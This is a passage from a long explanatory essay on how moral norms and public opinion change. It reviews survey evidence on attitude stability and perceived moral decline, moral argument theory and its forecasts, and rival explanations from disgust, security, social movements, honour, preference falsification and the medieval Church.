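
Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political hostility, the pandemic and politicians' rhetoric made prejudice more acceptable, though their data cannot separate these causes. Some of the rise in race bias may be a return to earlier levels. PsyPost describes research in which implicit race bias dropped abruptly when the Black Lives Matter protests began in 2020, then gradually rose again as attention faded. A return to earlier levels would not explain why conservatives' attitudes to gay people hardened.

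The size of the change is uncertain, partly because the volunteers are not a random sample of Americans. About two-thirds are women and four-fifths have been to college. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the data so that each month had the same mix of gender, race, education, age and politics, but weighting cannot correct for a change in, for example, which conservatives choose to visit the site. The forecast was also less precise than its prediction of zero suggests. For explicit attitudes to sexuality, 94 percent of the monthly averages fell within the range meant to contain 80 percent of them.

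The long decline in anti-gay bias appears to have stalled among these American volunteers and reversed among the conservatives. Race, skin-tone, disability and body-weight bias had also risen for about a year around 2016 before falling again, but this time the rise has lasted longer. The new data do not cover gender stereotypes or other countries, and Kurdi and colleagues' international series ends in 2019.

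### How often adults change their minds

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question. Whether a reversal like this lasts depends partly on whether adults change their views permanently. Finding that out requires surveying the same people repeatedly, because surveys of different people show only that overall opinion changed.

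Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, each of which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They compared two explanations for why people change their answers. Under "active updating", a person has moved to a new position and will tend to stay there. Under "settled dispositions", a person's outlook is fixed early in life, and an answer that departs from it reflects a passing mood or a mistake.

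The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they are settled, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)]

Here α is a constant, β measures how consistent people's answers are, and φ divides the weight between the two earlier answers. A φ of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and values closer to 1 mean more of the changes last.

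One example is a survey question about whether a woman who has been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. The 18 additional people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

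Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions and scales for lasting change in people's answers. About 40 percent showed none, including many on gender, race and civil liberties. The share of people who seemed to change lastingly was below 1 percent on most questions and never above 5 percent. On some questions, the lasting changes were mostly among people aged 30 or younger. These results suggest that opinion shifts mainly because new generations replace old ones.

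Gay rights were an exception, as all six questions about them showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana grew over these years too, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. Adults who changed their views of gay people in the 2000s may be able to change them again, so the reversal after 2020 is less surprising than one on marijuana would be.

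The study measures how rare lasting change is, not how much of the total shift in opinion came from persuasion and how much from replacement. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, φ would not register the shift because α would absorb it. Even if only 1 percent of adults changed lastingly every two years, all in the same direction, about 10 percent would have changed after twenty years.

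Other researchers think four years is too short to judge. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides disagree because they have asked whether adults change, when it is more useful to ask how much they change.

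### Why people think morals are declining

Most people believe that morality is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 poll questions about whether other people's morals had changed, which 220,772 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said that morals had declined. People were as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

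Americans' descriptions of the behaviour of people around them barely changed between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about present behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans. Pollsters asked, for example, whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers. If morals had been falling for seventy years, the answers should have become steadily worse.

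Mastroianni and Gilbert think two biases combine to create the impression of decline. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad. Their memories of bad events also fade faster than those of good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

If this explanation is right, the impression should weaken where people have mostly favorable information, or no memories at all. In one experiment, participants said that the individuals they knew personally had become kinder and more honest since 2005, although they thought people in general had become less so. In another, participants rated people's morality in different years on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year participants turned 20, 5.13 for the year they were born, and 5.14 for twenty years before their birth. On average, then, they thought the decline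 had started at about the time they were born. These results fit the explanation but, as Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge, don't prove that it is what causes the impression.

Their data are good evidence against a steep fall in everyday decency, but they can't rule out a gentle one, because people differ so much in any given year that a slow drift would explain little of the variation. A steady fall of a fifth of a standard deviation over the whole period would account for only about 0.3 percent of it.

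The data also provide little information about moral norms. When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected questions about perceived decline, they left out topics whose moral importance had changed over time or on which Americans disagreed, such as churchgoing. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes most of what a religious conservative means by moral decline. Someone who thinks that accepting cohabitation made Sweden worse could agree with every number in the study. Participants did see some specific improvements. Fifty-nine percent said the treatment of African Americans had got better, and 50 percent said the same about the treatment of gay people.

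### Records older than surveys

No opinion polls exist for earlier centuries, so researchers rely on records of what people did and what the law allowed. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite historical work showing large falls in murder, slavery and conquest over the last few centuries. These records cover the worst things people do to each other and contain much less about ordinary kindness.

The death penalty has an unusually clear record, because each abolition has a date. Venezuela abolished it in 1863, when almost no other country had done so, and more than half of the world's countries have now abolished it for all crimes. Abolition has not always been permanent. The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 1987, restored it in 1993 and abolished it again in 2006. The law can also change without majority support. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, polls showed that most French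 people wanted to keep it.

The World Values Survey covers about forty years, less than 1 percent of the time since writing began. Jackson and Medvedev accept that the divergence they found may be limited to the period after decolonisation and the Cold War. In the centuries when northern Europe's rulers were reviving Roman law, a forty-year study of the region could have found judicial torture becoming steadily more common.

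## Why positions backed by arguments about harm and fairness gain support

If selection rather than drift explains why acceptance of cohabitation rose in so many countries, something must have favoured that norm over its rival. The Swedish researchers Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling introduced moral argument theory in 2015. It proposes that the advantage comes from the kinds of arguments people can give for each norm.

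### Individualizing and binding arguments

The theory sorts arguments using moral foundations theory, a scheme from psychology that reduces moral reasons to a few basic concerns. Individualizing arguments, such as "we should not be cruel", appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, which are about what happens to individuals. Binding arguments, such as "we should conform to the traditions of society", appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, which are about the group and its ideals.

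Many issues have arguments of both kinds. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually argue that it is unfair to deny some couples the right to marry, while opponents usually appeal to purity or authority. An opinion has an argument advantage if individualizing arguments support it better than they support its opposite. This measure is meant to predict which opinion will spread and does not show which one is right.

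Eriksson and Strimling assume that individualizing arguments matter to nearly everyone, while binding arguments matter only to some people. They call people who respond to both kinds moral conservatives and people who respond only to individualizing arguments moral liberals, though most people fall somewhere in between. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, measured how much 375 Americans cared about each kind of concern on a scale from 0 to 5. Liberals averaged 3.7 for individualizing concerns and 1.8 for binding ones, and conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* cites a similar finding by other psychologists. In their experiment, both liberals and conservatives gave far more weight to individualizing concerns when they made moral judgements under mental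 strain.

The theory also assumes that people sometimes hear arguments for opinions they don't hold, and occasionally change their minds. It doesn't require every opinion to rest on an argument, or most arguments to succeed.

The remaining assumption is that only certain arguments can credibly support a given opinion, and that people roughly agree on which ones. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 568 Americans. Participants answered a moral question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty, and ticked the general arguments that supported their answer. They then ticked the arguments they expected someone on the other side to give. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.93, while 0.94 would be expected between two random halves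 of the sample. Answers from Britain, Israel and Brazil were also close to the American ones.

### How the model works

When an opinion has an argument advantage, liberals who hold it are hard to talk out of it, because many of the arguments against it mean little to them, so it spreads among liberals. Conservatives find the arguments on both sides equally convincing and move towards whichever opinion they hear more often. As more liberals adopt the advantaged opinion, conservatives hear it more often and move towards it too.

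Eriksson and Strimling turned this into a model in which *q* is the share of liberals in the population, *l* is the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, and *c* is the share of conservatives who hold it. The share of the whole population that holds it is then *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

In each time step, a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument for the opinion of someone picked at random. If that opinion differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability *s*. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with the same probability, but away from it only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1. The changes in one step are:

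change in *l* = *ds*[*a*(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)(*l* − *c*)]

change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. Of every 1,000 liberals, 500 oppose the opinion. Half of those hear from a supporter, and a tenth of that half, or 25 people, switch to supporting it. Supporters switch away at half that rate, so the opinion loses 12.5 people, and support among liberals rises from 50 to 51.25 percent. Among conservatives, 25 in every 1,000 switch each way, so support stays at 50 percent. In the second step, support among liberals reaches about 52.45 percent, and conservatives start to follow them, reaching 50.06 percent.

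Adding the two groups together, weighted by size, gives a simpler formula for the whole population:

change in *p* = *dsaq* × *l*(1 − *p*)

If there are no liberals, or neither side has an argument advantage, average opinion doesn't change. Otherwise, as long as someone initially holds the advantaged opinion, support for it grows until everyone holds it. In the formula, conservatives pass opinions on without favouring either side, so all of the net change comes from liberals who hear an argument against the advantaged opinion and are not persuaded.

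### Tests on American opinion

The first large test, in 2019, covered 74 moral issues and 44 years of American polls. According to Jansson and Strimling, argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, and binding arguments explained little. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says opinion moves slowly on some issues, such as euthanasia and a ban on pornography, because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

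Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, examined 35 policies and found a correlation of 0.79 between a policy's advantage in arguments about harm and fairness and its trend in support. Support for legal abortion on request rose from 35 percent in 1978 to 52 percent in 2018, while support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018. They also reasoned that if people must understand an argument to be persuaded by it, support for policies with this advantage should be higher among people with better verbal ability, and this gap should be widest among liberals. Both predictions held after they controlled for education, income and several other factors.

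These studies explained changes that had already happened. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) instead published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey data came out. They compared their forecasts with two simple alternatives, one assuming that opinion would not change and one extending each opinion's past trend. The pandemic delayed the survey, so they lengthened the forecasts from two years to three. The survey, held in 2020 and 2021, included 60 of the 102 questions.

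| Forecast based on | Mean squared error, all 60 questions | Mean squared error without 14 event-linked questions | Direction right, all 60 | Direction right without the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 15.7 | 68% | 76% |
| Past trend | 29.7 | 18.3 | 60% | 61% |
| No change | 32.7 | 21.3 | none predicted | none predicted |

The argument-based forecast passed the test its creators had set in advance, which was to beat the assumption that opinions would not change. The margin was small, with a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. The forecast explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much opinions moved, and its average error was no smaller than that of extending past trends.

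Strimling and colleagues attribute the forecast's weaker performance to unusual conditions. The survey switched from in-person interviews to a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol probably also changed some opinions abruptly. When they excluded 14 questions related to those events, the forecast explained 39 percent of the variation. Their explanation is reasonable, but they chose which questions to drop after seeing the results, so the better result doesn't count as a second successful prediction.

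They also argue that the theory should do better over longer periods, because single events have a limited effect while arguments keep moving opinion in one direction. When they used opinion data up to 2010 to "predict" opinion in 2018, the mean squared error was 19.9 for predictions based on argument advantage, 27.8 for those based on past trends and 44.9 for those that assumed no change. But people rated the arguments after 2010, so the predictions based on argument advantage may have used information that wasn't available in 2010. Their published predictions run to 2030, so later surveys can provide a fairer test.

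### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

The 2025 study with the cohabitation figures extended the test to the rest of the world. Strimling and colleagues took opinions on 33 issues from the World Values Survey, its European counterpart and the International Social Survey Programme. They recruited 965 people online in the United States and Greece to rate, from 0 to 1, how well various arguments supported each side. The argument advantage of an opinion is its average rating for harm, fairness and liberty arguments minus the average for the opposite opinion. Accepting homosexuality had the largest advantage, at 0.57.

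Acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.65 log-odds per decade, which means the odds of accepting it grew by a factor of e^0.65, or about 1.9, every ten years. In a country where 30 percent accept homosexuality, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. After a decade they would be 0.82, which means 45 percent would accept it. Acceptance of cohabitation rose by only 0.14 log-odds per decade. At that rate, acceptance in the same country would go from 30 to 33 percent. Accepting cohabitation has an argument advantage of 0.45, nearly as large as that of accepting homosexuality, so positions with similar advantages can gain support at very different rates.

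Before collecting the ratings, Strimling and colleagues registered a plan to use only issues and societies with complete data, and to exclude societies that strongly restrict free speech. In that analysis, argument advantage correlated with opinion change at *r* = 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies, and at *r* = 0.54 for 15 issues in 14 societies. With all the data, the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage explained about 40 percent of the variation in rates of change. Positions with better binding arguments tended to lose support (*r* = −0.65). The plausible range for the 0.54 result runs from 0.04 to 0.83, so the relationship in that test could be strong or almost absent. The two sources also overlap, since both include homosexuality, premarital sex, adultery and abortion.

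As the theory predicts, opinion moved faster towards positions backed by arguments about harm and fairness in societies where people cared more about these concerns than about loyalty, authority and purity. The estimate is imprecise, and one end of its range is close to zero.

### Where the predictions failed

In the full data, opinion moved towards the side with the argument advantage on 19 of the 33 issues and away from it on 11. On the other three, either the advantage or the change was zero. Most of the 11 exceptions are issues where neither side had much of an advantage, such as lying or adultery, but three of them are more serious.

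The theory fails most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an argument advantage of 0.47, the largest of any opinion except acceptance of homosexuality, yet support fell by 0.24 log-odds per decade, enough to take a country from 50 to 44 percent support in ten years. Strimling and colleagues point out that the number of migrants has grown worldwide, and people may worry about economic and social effects that moral arguments don't capture. This may well be right, but it would mean that changing circumstances can outweigh one of the strongest argument advantages in the data, and the theory gives no way to predict when this will happen.

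Across 35 countries, acceptance of parents beating their children rose by 0.14 log-odds per decade, although the argument advantage clearly favored the opposing view (−0.28). American opinion on spanking, by contrast, had shifted nearly 12 percentage points in the predicted direction by the 2020–2021 survey, though the change in survey method may account for some of that. In the third failure, support for the view that convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake fell slightly, despite an argument advantage of 0.31.

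The theory also failed to predict the trend in opinion about keeping money that one has found, but in a different way. People rated the individualizing arguments as exactly balanced, so opinion should not have changed, but the odds of accepting it rose by about 40 percent per decade. The question had been asked more than once in only 16 countries, which is why neither this item nor the one about beating children was in the preregistered analysis. Estimates for individual societies are very noisy, as Strimling and colleagues acknowledge, and some rest on just two surveys. These two results may therefore reflect where and when the questions were asked, but the same caution applies to some of the theory's successes. For example, acceptance of premarital sex rose as predicted, but the World Values Survey figures for it come from only 31 countries.

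### Whether winning positions acquire better arguments

The model treats arguments as fixed, but researchers measured them only recently. Suppose that in 1970 few Americans thought of homosexuality as a question of fairness, and that campaigners taught them to see it that way. People who rate the arguments today would then give acceptance a large advantage partly because the campaign had worked. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change would be real, but the advantage would be both a cause and a result of the change.

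People do adapt their arguments to fit their positions. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people often use harm arguments strategically when they debate women's control over their own bodies. Jansson and Strimling's experiment also shows how flexible arguments can be, since they needed both a binding and an individualizing argument for every position. They wrote a binding argument for same-sex marriage (stable marriages make a stable society) and an individualizing one for military spending (a strong army protects human rights).

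Strimling and colleagues reply that only some arguments are credible for a given opinion, and that very different people agree on which ones. Ratings from Greece and the United States matched almost perfectly (0.96 out of 1), as did those of younger and older participants (0.97). The ratings are therefore consistent today, but people might have rated the arguments differently fifty years ago. The participants' average age was 38, so even most of the older half were too young to remember the debates of the 1960s. The Greek participants also took the survey in English and had to pass an English vocabulary test, so they may be a poor guide to how people argue in most of the 94 societies.

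Participants' own opinions may also affect their ratings. Vartanova and colleagues compared ratings from people who held an opinion with ratings from people who rejected it. In the United States, agreement between the two groups was 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.85 expected given sampling error. Agreement fell further below the maximum in Brazil (0.53, with a maximum of 0.72) and Israel (0.57, with a maximum of 0.69). If the gap arises because people credit their own side with better arguments, an opinion's measured advantage could grow just because the opinion became popular.

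Another reply is that American opinion trends have been stable for decades, as the theory predicts if argument advantages are stable. But other steady causes, such as growing economic security, would also produce steady trends. The forecasts published in advance are better evidence, because opinion changes after 2018 can't have influenced ratings given before the new survey data came out. Still, the ratings might partly reflect existing momentum, which would help explain why they predicted no better than past trends did. Strimling and colleagues accept that the assumption of fixed arguments "can only be approximately true" and expect ratings from more places and times to improve the predictions. Researchers can't survey people in the past, but they could classify the arguments in old newspapers and parliamentary debates.

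### Whether arguments change enough minds

Luttrell and Togans (2021) review research showing that the more people see an opinion as a moral matter, the less they change it in response to arguments or group pressure.

Jansson and Strimling tested the persuasion step directly. They asked Americans to rate their agreement with nine positions, such as support for universal healthcare, from −100 to 100, and to rate them again a week later. Just before the second rating, some participants read a short individualizing argument for each position (it is unfair if only the rich can see a doctor), some read a binding one (healthcare for all keeps the country strong), and some read nothing. The table shows the average change in agreement.

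| Group | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualizing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

As the theory requires, conservatives responded to both kinds of argument, while liberals responded only to individualizing ones. The effects are small on a 200-point scale, and nobody checked whether they lasted. Results for single issues were too noisy to interpret, and all the participants were Americans recruited through an online work site.

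Earlier experiments gave mixed results, partly because they tested a different idea. Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) proposed that arguments work best when they appeal to the audience's own values, which for conservatives meant binding arguments. Jansson and Strimling consider its results inconclusive on whether individualizing arguments also move conservatives. In another experiment they review, liberals responded to binding language, but only when it supported liberal positions. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, but it is a smaller problem than it seems because the model depends on liberals resisting arguments against the advantaged side. *The Moral Debater* (2022) asked people to rank computer-generated arguments by effectiveness. When the arguments challenged their own views, liberals ranked individualizing ones highest, which fits the theory, though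 people can rank an argument highly without changing their minds.

Eriksson and Strimling's main reply to doubts about persuasion is that rare changes are enough if more of them go one way than the other. In the first step of the worked example, most switches cancel out, so the advantaged side gains one person for every seven who switch. Kiley and Vaisey found that on most questions fewer than 1 percent of American adults lastingly changed their answer over two years. If 1 percent switched every two years, the advantaged side would gain about 0.7 percentage points per decade, whereas American support for legal abortion rose by about four points per decade. More liberals or a larger advantage would narrow the gap, but occasional persuasion among settled adults looks too slow to explain the faster trends.

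Eriksson and colleagues propose a solution to this problem. If young people begin with their elders' opinions and then discuss and revise them more than older adults do, each generation will start out closer to the positions backed by arguments about harm and fairness than the one before. Opinion would then change largely through cohort replacement, and arguments would explain why the young come to differ from the old. Jansson and Strimling, by contrast, hold that American opinion has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain it.

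If discussion drives the process, people who discuss politics often should have moved further toward the positions with an argument advantage. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* reports that frequent discussion has a stronger effect on opinions with a larger argument advantage. However, people who like discussing politics probably differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that discussion changed their minds. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that effective arguments move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. In the model, a taboo or a censor that stopped all discussion would set *d* to zero, and opinion would not change however large the argument advantage.

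## Other causes of moral change: emotion, security, social movements and competition

Argument advantage explained about 40 percent of the variation in how fast opinions moved on the 33 issues that Strimling and colleagues studied. Some of the rest is noise in the surveys, but other causes could explain much of it. Researchers have proposed that norms also change because of the feelings an act arouses, the security people grow up with, pressure from social movements, and competition between groups. Several of these causes could operate at once, but they give different reasons to expect a trend to continue.

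### Acts that disgust or upset people

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002) that it is more useful to ask why some norms survive than how they began. He proposes that people are more likely to keep a rule if it forbids something that already disgusts or upsets them, which is a kind of content bias.

Nichols tested the idea on a book of manners for boys that the Dutch scholar Erasmus published in 1530. He found that its rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving bodily fluids, were much more likely than its other rules to have survived to the present.

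Even young children distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In an experiment reported in *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) found that people judge disgusting breaches of manners, such as spitting at the table, more like moral wrongs than like breaches of convention.

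Norbert Elias, the sociologist who linked falling homicide rates to stronger states, also studied old books of manners and thought that what people found disgusting had changed. *Public Health and the Civilizing Process* summarises his view that people's sense of shame and delicacy shifted first, and that they justified the new rules as hygienic only afterwards. This is a problem for Nichols's test, since a modern reader who sorts Erasmus's rules may find some acts disgusting partly because the rules against them survived.

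The philosopher Neil Levy raises a different objection in his 2005 review of Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules*. He argues that if feelings gave certain norms even a small advantage, almost every society should have adopted those norms long ago. Yet fairly recent books of manners still advised polite people to spit on the ground and blow their noses on their fingers. Levy overstates how fast a small advantage would spread a norm. With the 10 percent advantage from the village example, a norm held by 1 percent of a large population would take about 48 generations, or more than a thousand years, to reach half the population. But people have presumably felt disgust for far longer than that, so the delay still needs explaining.

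Nichols has a partial explanation for the slow spread of norms against harm. People could not safely care about the suffering of animals, for example, while animals were a threat to them. Levy replies that this doesn't explain indifference to harmless animals. Nichols himself notes that the Hopi of North America knew birds could feel pain but did not count this as a reason not to hurt them.

The acceptance of homosexuality is an even harder case for Nichols. Many people who condemned it also found it disgusting, yet acceptance spread quickly in Strimling and colleagues' data, while positions with better binding arguments, such as appeals to purity, generally lost support. Nichols could answer that the disgust faded first, but then something else would have to explain why it faded.

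Recent changes in everyday norms are mixed too. The Templeton Foundation's *We're Getting More Tolerant* describes a cross-national study in which people in nearly every society had become stricter about arguing and flirting but more relaxed about crying and eating. The change on arguing fits Nichols's theory, because arguments upset bystanders, but the change on crying does not, because crying upsets them too.

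### Growing up safe

In Ronald Inglehart's explanation, which he later developed with Christian Welzel, people care most about whatever is scarce, and they form their basic values before adulthood and largely keep them. Someone who grew up with hunger or war will therefore tend to value order and a steady income, while someone who could take food and safety for granted will tend to care more about freedom and self-expression.

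On this account, prosperity changes values only after a delay. If a country became safe and prosperous in 1960, most of the change would come after about 1980, as people who had grown up in safety replaced those who had not. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that few adults make lasting changes to their views. Welzel's data also fit the account, since emancipative values rose fastest in knowledge economies.

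However, rich countries also differ from poor ones in their schools, religions, governments and families. People in wealthier countries trust strangers more, for example, but according to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), researchers don't yet know whether wealth causes trust or the reverse.

Researchers can separate the effects of a country's wealth from the effects of what families pass on by studying the children of immigrants. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) did this with more than 13,000 people born in Europe to immigrant mothers. It compared only people living in the same country, who had therefore grown up with the same national wealth, laws and institutions. If these conditions alone determined people's values, it should not matter where their mothers came from.

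People whose mothers came from countries with strong clans and extended families put more weight on obedience and trusted strangers less. The pattern remained after controls for income, education and experiences of discrimination. But the effects were small. A difference of one standard deviation in the strength of these family institutions went with a difference of 8 to 12 percent of a standard deviation in values.

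This is evidence that national prosperity is not the only influence, but it doesn't refute Inglehart and Welzel. Many immigrants' children grow up with less security than their neighbours, and controlling for their adult income can't fully account for that. Parents who grew up in hardship may also teach their children the values they learned from it.

The security explanation fits the Stockholm marriages poorly. If security loosens norms, comfortable people should have been the first to abandon the rule against cohabitation. Instead, poor workers became known for breaking it, partly because they could not afford to marry. The theory also does not easily explain why American liberals and conservatives diverged after 2020. A period of insecurity might explain why conservatives became more hostile to gay people, but liberals lived through the same period without becoming more hostile.

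### Pressure from below

Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument alone can change the minds of people who benefit from an unjust practice. Her main case is the abolition of slavery. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, Anderson (2015) concludes that philosophical arguments against slavery, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome biases that came from racism and inequality.

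In her account, people who can enforce their wishes have no need to listen to those below them. Protest, disobedience and refusal to work make complaints harder to ignore, so the powerful have to start giving reasons that others might accept. She thinks those who suffer under a practice must take part in this conflict themselves, because others easily misjudge how the practice affects them.

Struggles over moral change can continue after a law changes. When slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour would mean. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how freed people disputed the terms they were offered, and how their resistance helped shape others' understanding of freedom. Moody-Adams similarly argues in *Making Space for Justice* that philosophers can learn from social movements what justice requires.

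Animals are a difficult case for Anderson because they can't organise a movement. But people have banned some forms of cruelty to them, and Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, credits the animal rights movement with changing how people think about food. So moral improvement doesn't always require contention by the victims. A weaker version of Anderson's claim, that victims who can't resist usually wait longer for improvement, fits the growth of factory farming quite well.

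### Honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah also thinks that good arguments are often not enough. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he points out that Chinese critics had objected to footbinding long before it ended. He thinks attitudes changed in the late nineteenth century because educated Chinese people began to see the custom as foreigners did and felt that it disgraced their country.

Shame gave reformers a motive, but a daughter with unbound feet still might not find a husband. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each promise made it safer for another family to stop binding. A custom that had lasted for about a thousand years largely disappeared within a generation.

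Honour can support either side of a moral question. Families originally bound their daughters' feet for status, and criticism from abroad can make people defend a custom more fiercely. Appiah's explanation therefore needs an account of whose respect people want. It explains little where a norm changes without such an audience, as when the working-class neighbours of the maid in Södermalm didn't hold her living arrangements against her.

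### Opinions that people hide

Footbinding ended quickly because each family's choice depended on what others did. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that stated opinions can depend on other people in the same way. People often pretend to support a norm because they fear what others would think of them, which he calls preference falsification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *How Change Happens* (2019), uses this idea to explain why social movements can succeed suddenly.

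Suppose that all 100 adults in a town privately accept unmarried couples but condemn them in public. Two will say what they think regardless of what others do. Five more will do so once 2 have spoken, 13 more once 7 have, 30 more once 20 have, and the last 50 once 50 have. The number who openly accept unmarried couples therefore rises from 2 to 7, then 20, 50 and 100.

Now suppose the group of five is slightly more cautious and waits for three people to speak instead of two. Nobody follows the first two, so 98 percent of the town still appears to condemn unmarried couples. An honest, secret poll would give the same result in both towns. But one outspoken newcomer to the second town would start the whole cascade.

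Kuran's best-known example is eastern Europe in 1989, when communist governments that had seemed secure fell within months, to the surprise of many of their opponents. If he is right, such changes are hard to predict because nobody knows how much support each person needs before speaking out. They can also go in the opposite direction. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that politicians made prejudice more acceptable after 2020, which would fit a cascade in which people voiced views they had kept to themselves.

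Cascades explain slow, steady trends poorly. Acceptance of cohabitation, for example, rose only slowly on average across countries. The theory also takes private opinions as given, so it can explain why people in the town began to speak openly but not why they had come to accept unmarried couples.

### Competition between groups

Norms can also spread because the groups that hold them have more surviving children, conquer their neighbours, or attract migrants and imitators. This can happen even if no individual finds the norm convincing at first.

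Schulz and colleagues begin their history of the family with this kind of competition. After farming began about 12,000 years ago, communities that could unite many people were better at defending land and organising work. Clans and marriage between cousins helped bind families together, so these customs spread. People who grew up with them learned to obey their elders and be loyal to relatives, and had less reason to trust strangers or treat them fairly.

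Schulz and colleagues argue that the medieval Church then broke up these large families in much of Europe. From about 500 CE, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, extended its ban on marriage between relatives until it covered sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, legal adoption and arranged marriage, and it often required newlyweds to set up their own household. By 1500, most people in western Europe lived in small families without strong clans. The theory is that having to deal with strangers more often made them more individualistic and less conformist.

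To test this, Schulz and colleagues estimated how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church and compared this with 17 measures of psychology and behaviour. One measure was the number of parking tickets that United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid when they had immunity from punishment. Centuries under the Church correlated at 0.63 with a combined scale of individualism and fairness to strangers. After controls for geography, populations with 500 more years under the Church differed by about one standard deviation on several measures.

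Comparisons within countries reduce the risk that national wealth or government explains the pattern. Across 92 Italian provinces, a doubling of the rate of cousin marriage was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. This association held after controls for schooling, and it was not just a difference between northern and southern Italy.

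The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, so its influence should be weaker than the Western Church's, and in the comparison between countries it was. Among the children of immigrants, however, each century that the mother's country had spent under the Eastern Church was associated with a larger increase in individualism than a century under the Western Church (0.035 against 0.024 standard deviations), and a larger fall in conformity.

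Neighbouring and related societies also tend to resemble one another for many reasons, which can make one cause look stronger than it is. In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts reanalysed data from 148 countries and used a family tree of languages to account for shared history. An extra century under the Western Church was associated with a reduction in the strength of kinship institutions of 0.23 standard deviations before this correction and 0.06 after it. The original estimate looks too large, but the correction may go too far, because if the Church spread among peoples with related languages, the correction would also remove some of the Church's real effect.

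Passmore and Watts also question the direction of cause and effect. The measure of exposure counts only years in which a country's leaders had adopted the Church's marriage rules, and leaders may have adopted them more readily where families were already small. Genetic and linguistic evidence suggests that monogamy was common in Europe long before Christianity.

The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall argue in Perspectives on History (2020) that no early medieval Church was powerful enough to impose such rules, and that there is no evidence that ordinary people obeyed them. Cousin marriage was also very common in Europe between 1750 and 1850. Charles Darwin, for example, married his first cousin in 1839. Schulz and colleagues can reply that exposure to the Church explains about 41 percent of the variation in cousin marriage among regions of Spain, France and Italy. That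 is hard to explain if nobody followed the rules, but the marriage rates come from the twentieth century and can't show what medieval villagers did.

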